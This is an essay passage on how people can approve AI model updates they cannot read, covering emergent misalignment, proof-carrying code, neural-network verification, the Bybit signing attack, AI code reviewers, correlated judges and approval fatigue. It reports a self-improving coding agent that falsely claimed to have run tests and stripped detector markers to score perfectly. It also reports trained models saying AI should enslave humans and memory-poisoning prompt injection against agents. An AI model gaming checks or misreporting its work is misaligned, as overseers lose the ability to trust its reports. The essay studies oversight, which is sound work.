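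The weekly pipeline is exposed to this effect if the AI system that writes the better answers is a copy of the model being trained, which may well be the case. The engineer could not detect the problem by reading the corrected answers, but a training record would show that both models were derived from the same earlier model. The engineer could then insist that a model from an unrelated family write the answers.

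### Training on bad code

*Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that any competent programmer could see was bad. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

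They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Their controls show that the result depends on context. A model trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code after the researchers changed the users' messages to ask for insecure examples for a computer security class. A reviewer who saw only the code could not tell this harmless training set from the harmful one.

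Later work produced the same result with other training data, but at widely varying rates. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, even with some very small models. In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) trained nine newer open models on the insecure code and found a misalignment rate of only 0.68%, compared with 0.07% before the training. OpenAI researchers found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour.

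Emergent misalignment is a weaker objection to process approval than the owl experiment, because careful reviewers could have rejected the insecure code. It matters more because it suggests that an ordinary mistake in the training data can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. If the pipeline put bad advice about refunds into the data, the engineer might expect the model to repeat it and test nothing else, but the updated model might also answer medical questions differently. Even when a plan specifies the training in advance, the resulting model still needs broad tests.

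### A program that arrives with its proof

A proof can provide a guarantee for every possible input, which neither tests nor a description of the process can do. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) showed how a computer could safely run a stranger's program without anyone reading it or trusting its author.

The owner of the computer first publishes a safety policy. The author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. On arrival, one tool reads the program and works out what has to be true for it to be safe, and a second tool checks that the proof establishes exactly that. For an instruction that reads item i from a list of n items, numbered from 0, the requirement would be:

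```
instruction:    read list[i]
must hold:      0 ≤ i and i < n
```

If the surrounding code has already tested both conditions, the proof is short. If an attacker changes the program in transit, what must be proved may change, and the old proof may fail. If the old proof still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

The author has to find the proof, which can take great ingenuity, but checking it requires only confirming that each step follows a fixed rule. In an early trial, Necula and Peter Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their policy allowed a filter to read the message and a small scratch area, to write only to the scratch area, and to jump only forward, so that it always finished. The computer checked each proof within a few milliseconds and then ran the filter at full speed without further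 checks.

In this kind of checked endorsement, the author supplies both the program and the proof, but the policy and the checking tools must come from the approver. Those tools can be large. Appel pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that one commercial version needed 23,000 lines of code just to work out what had to be proved, and a mistake there could let a dangerous program through. He proposed deriving the requirements from basic logic and a description of the processor, which leaves much less to trust.

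### Can a system prove that its successor is better?

Jürgen Schmidhuber carried the idea furthest with the Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003. This hypothetical program contains a description of itself, its hardware, what it knows about its surroundings and the goal it is supposed to achieve. While part of it works on the goal, another part searches for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

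```
expected success if I install this rewrite now
    > expected success if I keep searching
```

The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof, and it can replace any part of itself, including its proof search. No person has to approve the change, but someone has to write the goal and the axioms correctly at the start.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in useful ways, because proving that a change to a complicated program will help is almost always impractical. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps the versions that still work in an archive and picks some of them to modify in the next round, including some that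 are not the current best.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20%, and 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot, up from 14.2%. Only the code around the language model changed. No proof-based system has achieved comparable gains. But the researchers found that some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, one version removed the markers that their detector relied on, and so scored perfectly without solving the problem. A proof that false claims had become rarer would have ruled out this way of cheating, provided that someone could define a false claim precisely.

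There is also a logical limit to how far a system can trust its successor. Let T be the axioms and rules with which an agent proves things, and suppose that its successor will use T as well and will take any action that T proves safe. The agent cannot foresee all the successor's proofs, so to approve it in general, it has to show that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this:

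```
if T proves:        "if T proves P, then P is true"
then T also proves: P
```

If T could prove, for every statement P, that P is true whenever T proves it, then T would prove every P, including 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove this about itself or about a successor's equally strong system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined the consequences for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent can approve a successor that reasons with a weaker system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last.

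The theorem rules out general trust in a successor's reasoning, but not specific proofs about a specific program. Someone outside the agent can also use a stronger system. In 2006, John Harrison similarly had to add an axiom to HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove its full logic sound. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping one fixed checker and requiring each successor to submit its own proof, as proof-carrying code does. For the weekly update, the theorem matters much less than the difficulty of proving anything about a model of that size.

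### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Most proofs about neural networks track ranges of values. Suppose a network calculates 2x − y, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. The result must be between 1 and 4, so it is never negative. A verification program repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. The ranges usually grow too wide to prove anything, so the program splits the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

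Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a related method, Reluplex, on experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They proved, for instance, that one network would never give certain wrong advice about an aircraft approaching from a specified range of directions and distances.

Later tools handle much larger networks but usually prove less about them. The standard property is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular picture do not alter the network's answer. One image classifier in an annual competition for verification tools had 138 million parameters, but the properties concerned only slight changes to individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, De Palma and colleagues trained networks specially to make proofs easier. Their best network classified about 80% of the test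 pictures correctly, and they could prove robustness for about 63% of them when each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. With changes of up to 8 steps, the proven share fell to about 35%.

Results for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are more modest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They could write shorter proofs when they better understood how the network picked the number. Proof may therefore still depend on inspection, at least when trying every input would take too long. As of 2026, no published proof covers anything close to a deployed language model's open-ended conversations.

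Even a valid proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, which can differ from the network running on a computer. Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited small rounding errors in computer arithmetic to find inputs that fooled image classifiers, even though the classifiers had passed a verification tool's robustness check.

### Reading the specification

A proof shows only that the artifact meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. Necula and Lee's policy would accept a packet filter that rejects every message, since such a filter reads and writes nothing it shouldn't. Similarly, a program required only to return a list in ascending order could return an empty list every time. To rule this out, the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

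Experts make mistakes of this sort. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems that other researchers had formally verified, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the software around the verified parts, from the specifications and from the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. An approver would have had to study the assumptions to discover what could still go wrong.

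A specification can also be long. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, proved that about 8,700 lines of code do what a 4,900-line specification describes. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer could read the code in about 22 hours, the specification in about 12 and the proof, which runs to some 200,000 lines, in 500. A machine can check the proof, so she can read the specification instead of the code. This saves her only about 10 hours, though the specification is also more abstract and leaves out many details she would otherwise have to follow.

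For the weekly update, nobody knows how to write the specification. A proof of "Never promise a refund that the policy forbids" needs an exact rule for what counts as a promise. A list of forbidden phrases would miss "you'll see the money on Friday". The company could use another language model to identify promises, but the specification would then contain millions of parameters that the engineer can't read.

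The company can prove more if it verifies the software around the model instead of the model itself. Suppose the model can only request refunds, and an ordinary program of a few hundred lines pays them. Someone could prove that this program never pays more than the customer spent, whatever the model requests. The engineer can read that specification in one line, and the guarantee would hold after every weekly update as long as the payment program stays the same. The proof would not stop the model from telling a customer that a larger refund was on its way.

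## Can the approver rely on a display, a summary or another reviewer?

The engineer relies on a program to display even a one-line specification on her screen. She reviews the weekly update through a page with a description, some test scores and perhaps comments from an AI reviewer. She is approving the update itself, so her approval depends on whatever turned the update file into that page.

### What you see is what you sign

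Designers of digital signatures faced this problem in the 1990s. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact sequence of bits. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined "what you see is what you sign" for the further requirement that those bits mean what the signer thought they meant.

Taken literally, the phrase is wrong, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. Nobody sees the bits. A program converts them into letters and images, and the signer reads the result. They propose two conditions instead. The signing device and the display must receive the same bits, and what the signer sees must mean the same as what any later reader sees, on any computer:

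```
signer_display(document)  means the same as  reader_display(document)
```

A blurred fax of a contract can meet the second condition, but a contract with one clause in white letters on a white page does not, because another program may show that clause in black. The condition is hard to verify because it covers every program that might open the document. Josang and Alfayyadh add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature is only as secure as the computer that produces it, however strong the mathematics.

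On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three authorized people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, without touching the signature system. They got in through the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet software. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The altered code targeted only Bybit's wallets, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes, so other customers of the wallet software had little chance of noticing it.

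Three signatures gave much less protection than they seemed to, because all the signers relied on the same page. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls any given display:

```
three separate displays, all compromised:   0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001
one shared display, compromised:            0.01
```

The signers' own devices could have provided a second view of the request, although Rivas and colleagues do not know what those devices showed. A device that displays a request independently of the web page can expose a substitution. But much of this request consisted of codes that people cannot read, and the genuine and altered versions looked alike. The analysts conclude that the signers trusted the web page without checking carefully, and that a simpler wallet would have given them requests they could read. A second display of the weekly update would have the same weakness,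 because people cannot read ten million parameters on any screen.

Transparent endorsement would not have prevented the theft. The attackers could read everything they supplied, and only the approvers were in the dark.

### Tying the approval to the file

The cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, that protect a training record can also ensure that the company deploys the file the engineer reviewed. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The engineer signs the fingerprint, and the deployment program checks it:

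```
approval:     the engineer signs H(reviewed file)
deployment:   install a file only if H(file) equals the signed value
```

A fingerprint check prevents anyone from swapping a file after the approver accepts it, but it doesn't test whether the approver was right. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, demonstrate both points with Lightcap, a system in which a language model checks answers before publication. They prove that nobody can publish a different answer under an existing approval without finding two texts with the same fingerprint. The proof makes no assumption about how well the model checks answers, and the model checked them badly. Human annotators had found unsupported claims in 302 of 900 test answers, and the largest version of the model approved 291 of those.

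An approval can also go out of date even if the file doesn't change. If the company shortens its refund period on Tuesday, an update that the engineer approved on Monday still matches its fingerprint but gives customers the wrong deadline. She could limit this by signing the version of the refund policy together with the update, so that a new policy cancels the approval.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything else that shapes the model's answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users on X with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. These changes leave the weights as they were, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would not reveal them. Some companies also compress a model's weights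 before customers use them. The engineer would then have to test the compressed file, or repeat the compression herself and compare fingerprints.

Customers who only send messages and receive answers have no file to check. Chauvin and colleagues devised a test that customers can use to detect changes. It repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. If the average probabilities later shift by more than their normal fluctuation, something has changed. The test could detect a single step of training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. Changes made through small adapters were harder to detect. The test works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and 23% of the services the researchers reached through one large marketplace did. It also doesn't show whether a change was an improvement.

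With ordinary software, people review source code, but computers run a translation of it. A build is reproducible if anyone who translates the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several groups can then build the program separately and compare the fingerprints of their files. This would help against an attack like the one on the compression software XZ Utils in 2024, where part of a backdoor was in the published release but missing from the public source repository.

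Matching builds show that a program came from certain source code and tools, but not that the code or tools are safe. A compiler translates source code into a program that can run, and in 1984 Ken Thompson described one that inserts a backdoor into the login program. It also inserts the code that does this into every new version of itself. The source code of both programs looks clean, and everyone who builds them with that compiler gets matching fingerprints. An accidental fault, such as the `debug_assert!` mistake in the Bun port, would also appear identically in every build.

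A weight update has no readable source that could serve this purpose. The closest equivalents are the training data and code, but repeating a large training run rarely produces exactly the same weights.

### Confirming one exact value

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds an approval system around the display. It protects AI agents that keep notes from one session to the next. A hostile web page can plant text in those notes that takes effect weeks later, so PerMIT stores everything from outside as untrusted. A protected model plans and acts, but it receives only a placeholder for each untrusted value, much as the planner in SA-CUA does. A second model, which has no tools, searches the notes. The protected model can read or use a value only after a gate has displayed the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model has accepted it.

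In one example, a user asks the agent to email her dentist's phone number to her sister. The notes the agent searches contain the number and a planted instruction to forward her files to a stranger. If the search returns the number, the gate shows her "555-0100", she accepts, and the email contains exactly those characters. If the search returns the planted instruction, the gate shows her all of it and she can reject it.

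Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement and check the proofs for its single-user core with the proof checker Lean 4. According to the first theorem, Action Integrity, the user either typed each value that reaches a sensitive tool or accepted it in that exact form for that specific tool.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same typed input and random choices. The untrusted notes may differ in any way. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the protected model behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

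Both theorems assume that the display is faithful, so neither applies to a case like Bybit's, where the page was altered. The first also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. Jiang and colleagues write that in their system, trust means provenance and authorization, not factual correctness. If the user accepts a number that belongs to a different dentist, PerMIT treats it as trusted from then on.

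An acceptance also lasts longer than the task that prompted it. It covers one value and one tool, with no restriction on the task, the purpose, the date or the other contents of the request. Suppose the user accepts an accountant's email address so that the agent can send him a tax form. A month later, the agent may send her medical records to the same address without asking about the address again. Jiang and colleagues allow this to avoid repeated confirmations. They contrast it with TMA-NM, another system for agent memory, in which each authorization covers one specific action. That is safer, but the user has to answer more requests, and people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them.

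PerMIT requires a value to be approver-readable, at least in the sense that the gate presents it to the approver. It does not require the value's author to be able to read it, so it does not enforce transparent endorsement.

In tests with planted emails, no attack succeeded when a model operated the gate. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so the operator had few chances to make a harmful mistake.

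The weekly update consists of ten million parameters. A gate could display a one-line fingerprint that identifies the file exactly, but the engineer would learn nothing from it about how the model behaves.

### A true summary that leaves out the danger

When an artifact is too large to display, somebody usually summarizes it. Suppose the company's AI agent submits a code change with this description: "Customers can now check the status of a refund online. Adds one page and 14 tests. All tests pass." Among the new lines are these:

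```
order = find_order(number_typed_by_visitor)
show(order.refund_status, order.name, order.address)
```

Every sentence in the description is true. But the code doesn't check that the visitor placed the order, so anyone who types in a number can see a stranger's name and address. The 14 tests pass because each looks up an order that belongs to the customer in the test.

Test scores are summaries too, and an average can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose one in ten of the company's customers writes in Spanish, and the update makes answers to them much worse:

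```
             English (90%)   Spanish (10%)   all questions
last week         91%             90%            90.9%
update            98%             60%            94.2%
```

The pipeline can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 91% to 94%.

An author who writes the summary chooses what the approver thinks about, even if everything in it is true. This is why the program-counter label becomes untrusted when the engineer relies on the pipeline's description. The author need not have bad intent, since an AI agent that never considered the missing check cannot mention it.

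As with any large code change, the approver gets better evidence if she picks the questions herself. The author can leave out the problem without saying anything false, but if she asks him "Who can open this page?", he has to reveal it or give an answer that someone can prove false.

She could also ask a different model to write the summary. PerMIT's search model can summarize the notes it reads, but the system treats that summary as untrusted because hostile text may have shaped it. If a user accepts the summary at the gate, Jiang and colleagues assume that she has checked it against the sources it cites. That is reasonable for a short note, but with a million lines of code, she wanted the summary so that she wouldn't have to read the code herself.

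### How much do AI reviewers catch?

Companies already use AI reviewers on a large scale, as He and colleagues found. Researchers test these reviewers on old changes that contained bugs and count how many of the bugs they report.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which used 1,000 changes from public projects and 800 from one large company. Each change contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The reviewer was not told about the bug, and it succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified it. On the public projects, the best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. An older model, Opus 4.6, had found 47.7% five months earlier.

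The machine reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on the company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. They also did worse on large, varied changes, which people most want help with. They mostly read, and even the best one ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. They sometimes accepted a misleading description or comment, so the author of a change can influence a machine reviewer much as he can a human one.

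Every change in this test contained a bug, so the results do not show how often a reviewer raises false alarms about sound code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) shows why approvers should look at more than one measure. In that benchmark, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, so people who read them could easily come to trust it, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third, a much smaller share than in Yang and colleagues' test, though some of them could not run code or use other tools. The paper recommends that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide which changes are merged.

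Detection rates for security flaws vary just as widely. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight leading models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Detection ranged from 32.5% for the weakest model to 78.1% for the strongest. Adding Anthropic's specialized security software raised detection by 7.7 percentage points, while adding OpenAI's lowered it by 8.3 points, mostly because the reviewer more often reported nothing. An approver who knows only which model did the review therefore doesn't know how good the review was.

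### Critique and debate

The engineer may also read the AI's comments before deciding for herself. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using a model trained to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

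*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a more recent controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with or without an AI-written review. The AI's comments changed where they looked, and they found more minor problems. But they didn't find additional serious problems, save time or feel more confident. A list of plausible comments may use up attention that a reviewer would otherwise have spent looking for problems the AI missed.

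Debate gives the approver two opposing advisers. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story picked one. The debaters could quote passages, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

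The judge's position resembles the engineer's, since neither can inspect the thing in dispute. But a story contains sentences that settle most questions about it, and a debater can quote them. A debater who opposes the weekly update could similarly offer a conversation in which the model promises a forbidden refund, and the engineer could run it to check. The debater who defends the update can't quote anything to show that no such conversation exists. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may also overlook the same fault, in which case neither will raise it.

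### Who checked the reviewer?

An AI reviewer is itself an artifact that nobody can read. The engineer approves the update because reviewer A found nothing wrong with it. Somebody approved A, perhaps because reviewer B found nothing wrong with A, and B consists of unreadable weights as well. The models that describe weight updates in words need the same kind of approval. In the notation of checked endorsement, the problem is in the first line:

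```
verdict := endorse(A(update))
if verdict then live := endorse(update)
```

To trust the verdict, the approver must trust A and also trust that the update did not manipulate A while A was examining it. Ordinary software has the same problem, as Thompson's compiler shows, because a programmer who inspects a suspicious compiler uses other programs that also came from a compiler.

The regress of reviewers checking reviewers can stop at a checker people can read, such as a small program that verifies proofs. People can't read a learned reviewer this way, and the usual reply is that they can rely on its track record instead. On this view, if a reviewer has caught most of the faults in hundreds of known cases, nobody needs to understand how. Thorough testing would be practical because a company could test the reviewer once and then use it on thousands of changes.

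The Lightcap results support this reply. The checker's output was correctly formatted and looked careful, and only a comparison with human annotations revealed that it approved nearly everything. Alpay and Alpay then gave the same model a simpler instruction, to decide whether the evidence supported every factual claim. It now approved 41 of the 302 bad answers instead of 291, but it also rejected about a third of the good ones, up from about 5%. Testing on known cases distinguished the useless reviewer from the strict one, although nobody could read the model's weights.

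The same results show that a record of this kind must come from the exact model and instructions in use. The record also includes only faults that people have found. Bugs that programmers made by accident don't show how A handles an author who is trying to get past it. If the weekly pipeline can consult A without limit, it can revise an update until A accepts it, and A's past success with accidental bugs will be weak evidence about that update.

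### Ten reviewers who make the same mistake

If one reviewer is unreliable, the engineer might use several and rely on their agreement. This works well when their mistakes are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far that holds for language models that judge which of two answers is better. If two judges' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then n judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

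```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

ten open-model judges:        10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5
GPT, Claude and Grok:          3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)  ≈ 1.4
```

The ten judges were five small open models with two sets of instructions each. The three in the second line were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models made a panel more independent without always making its majority more accurate:

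| Panel, on the same 400 comparisons | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Other researchers have found shared errors in quite different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

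It is less clear how to choose reviewers that differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, which suggests using models from several developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from one company and judges from several. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Even using a different type of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models that grade work, and the two kinds still tended to be wrong in the same cases.

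PerMIT pools approvals on a larger scale. Users can share notes, and once ten of them have accepted an item for the same tool, everyone else can use it there without confirming it. If somebody rejects the item, a panel of later users decides, and 20 acceptances out of 31 clear it. Suppose each honest user has a 60% chance of spotting a poisoned item, and the attacker controls two accounts, one of which can join the panel. Jiang and colleagues bound the attacker's chance of success in any one attempt by adding two probabilities:

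```
all 8 honest users needed to accept it miss the poison:   0.4^8 ≈ 0.0007
at least 19 of 30 honest panel members miss the poison:         ≈ 0.0083
upper bound:                                                    ≈ 0.0090
```

A limit of 0.9% is impressive for reviewers who each miss 40% of poisoned items. But the calculation assumes that each honest reviewer still has a 60% chance of spotting the poison after the others have missed it. Now suppose that one poisoned item in ten looks harmless to every reviewer, and that each reviewer misses a third of the rest. The individual miss rate is still 40%, but the first line changes completely:

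```
each reviewer misses:    0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3      = 0.4
all eight miss:          0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^8  ≈ 0.1
```

The chance that all eight miss the poison is now about 150 times as high. In this example, the correlation between two reviewers' errors is only 0.17, lower than Hossain and colleagues measured among their ten open-model judges. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because they all misjudge the same one item in ten, so the chance that all of them miss the poison cannot fall below one in ten.

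Jiang and colleagues also found in simulations that correlated verdicts raise the risk, so they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. Their live experiment instead used a single model family, with up to 90 agents per run writing and reviewing the shared notes. None of 12 planted items gained enough endorsements to pass, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 22%. The simulation covered five billion attempts, but the researchers set the reviewers' accuracy in advance.

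The engineer can measure what a second reviewer adds by giving it cases that the first one missed. Yang, He and colleagues' results include a rough measurement of this for human and AI reviewers. Their best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change went in, and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards. The lower figure suggests that some bugs are hard for both people and AI. But the AI still found most of the bugs that got past the original review, so using it alongside a person could have stopped many of them if someone had acted on its comments. Neither figure includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

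## Does an approval count if the approver could not judge the artifact?

A company wants an approval to filter out bad artifacts, authorize deployment, and settle who is responsible afterwards. Detection rates measure only the filtering. An engineer who can't judge an update may still authorize its deployment and be responsible for the result.

Suppose the weekly update arrives on Monday with good test scores. The engineer looks at the page for two minutes and approves the update. By Wednesday, the model has told 400 customers that they can return opened software, which the company's policy forbids.

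Her approval failed as a filter. She would have accepted any update with those scores, so a script that approved every update with good scores would have let through the same ones. But she did give permission. The colleague who installed the update followed the rules, because someone with the authority to approve that file had done so. If he had installed it without asking, customers would have received the same wrong answers, but he would have broken the rules. Her approval also made her responsible, since her name is in the log and her manager will ask her what happened.

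In the formal model, endorsement is closest to permission, since it takes effect whether or not anyone has judged the contents. The same uninformed approval can be valid in the sense that it gives permission and worthless in the sense that it filters nothing, which is usually what people mean by those words.

### What people do at approval prompts

The best measurements of filtering come from much smaller approvals. Coding agents often ask their users for permission before running a command, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of these requests. The earlier figure, from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%.

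A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and compare a perfect reviewer with one who rejects 3% of commands at random:

| | Safe commands accepted | Dangerous commands accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Random reviewer | About 941 of 970 | About 29 of 30 | 97% |

If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of commands. Users may also supervise an agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent proceed without asking but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong.

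To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, an AI classifier that decides in the user's place. Its published totals imply these results:

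| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers caught six, about 5%. Asking them to check the classifier's decisions would have added very little protection.

If the 97% and the 13.6% applied to the same people, an approval would barely lower the odds that a command is dangerous. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, about one in 1,100 approved commands would be too.

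Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and developers may take more care with their own work. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than most real mistakes.

### Fatigue, habit and deference

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who have to answer too many requests stop reading them, which researchers call confirmation fatigue or approval fatigue. In a small study of a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

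Part of the problem is that many approval requests give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it covers whatever code the file contains. A user who accepts it approves something she hasn't seen, much as the engineer does with the update.

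People seem to reject more proposals when they can understand them. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and file edits come with much more information than the single line of code in most requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

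Reviewers of whole code changes may also relax with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes by AI agents, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The share of reviews approving the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share asking for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The approval rate for changes written by human programmers in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

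Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That argument is weak, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. People also follow advice that is plainly wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*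 (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations of a system's advice can make people trust wrong advice more. The engineer sees a page of good scores about 50 times a year, and most of those updates will probably be fine, so the engineer could easily start approving them out of habit and deferring to the scores.

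### Who gets the blame

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people cannot provide this oversight. The policies then let an agency justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its errors, and blame that person for any she misses.

One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the system's vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

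Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

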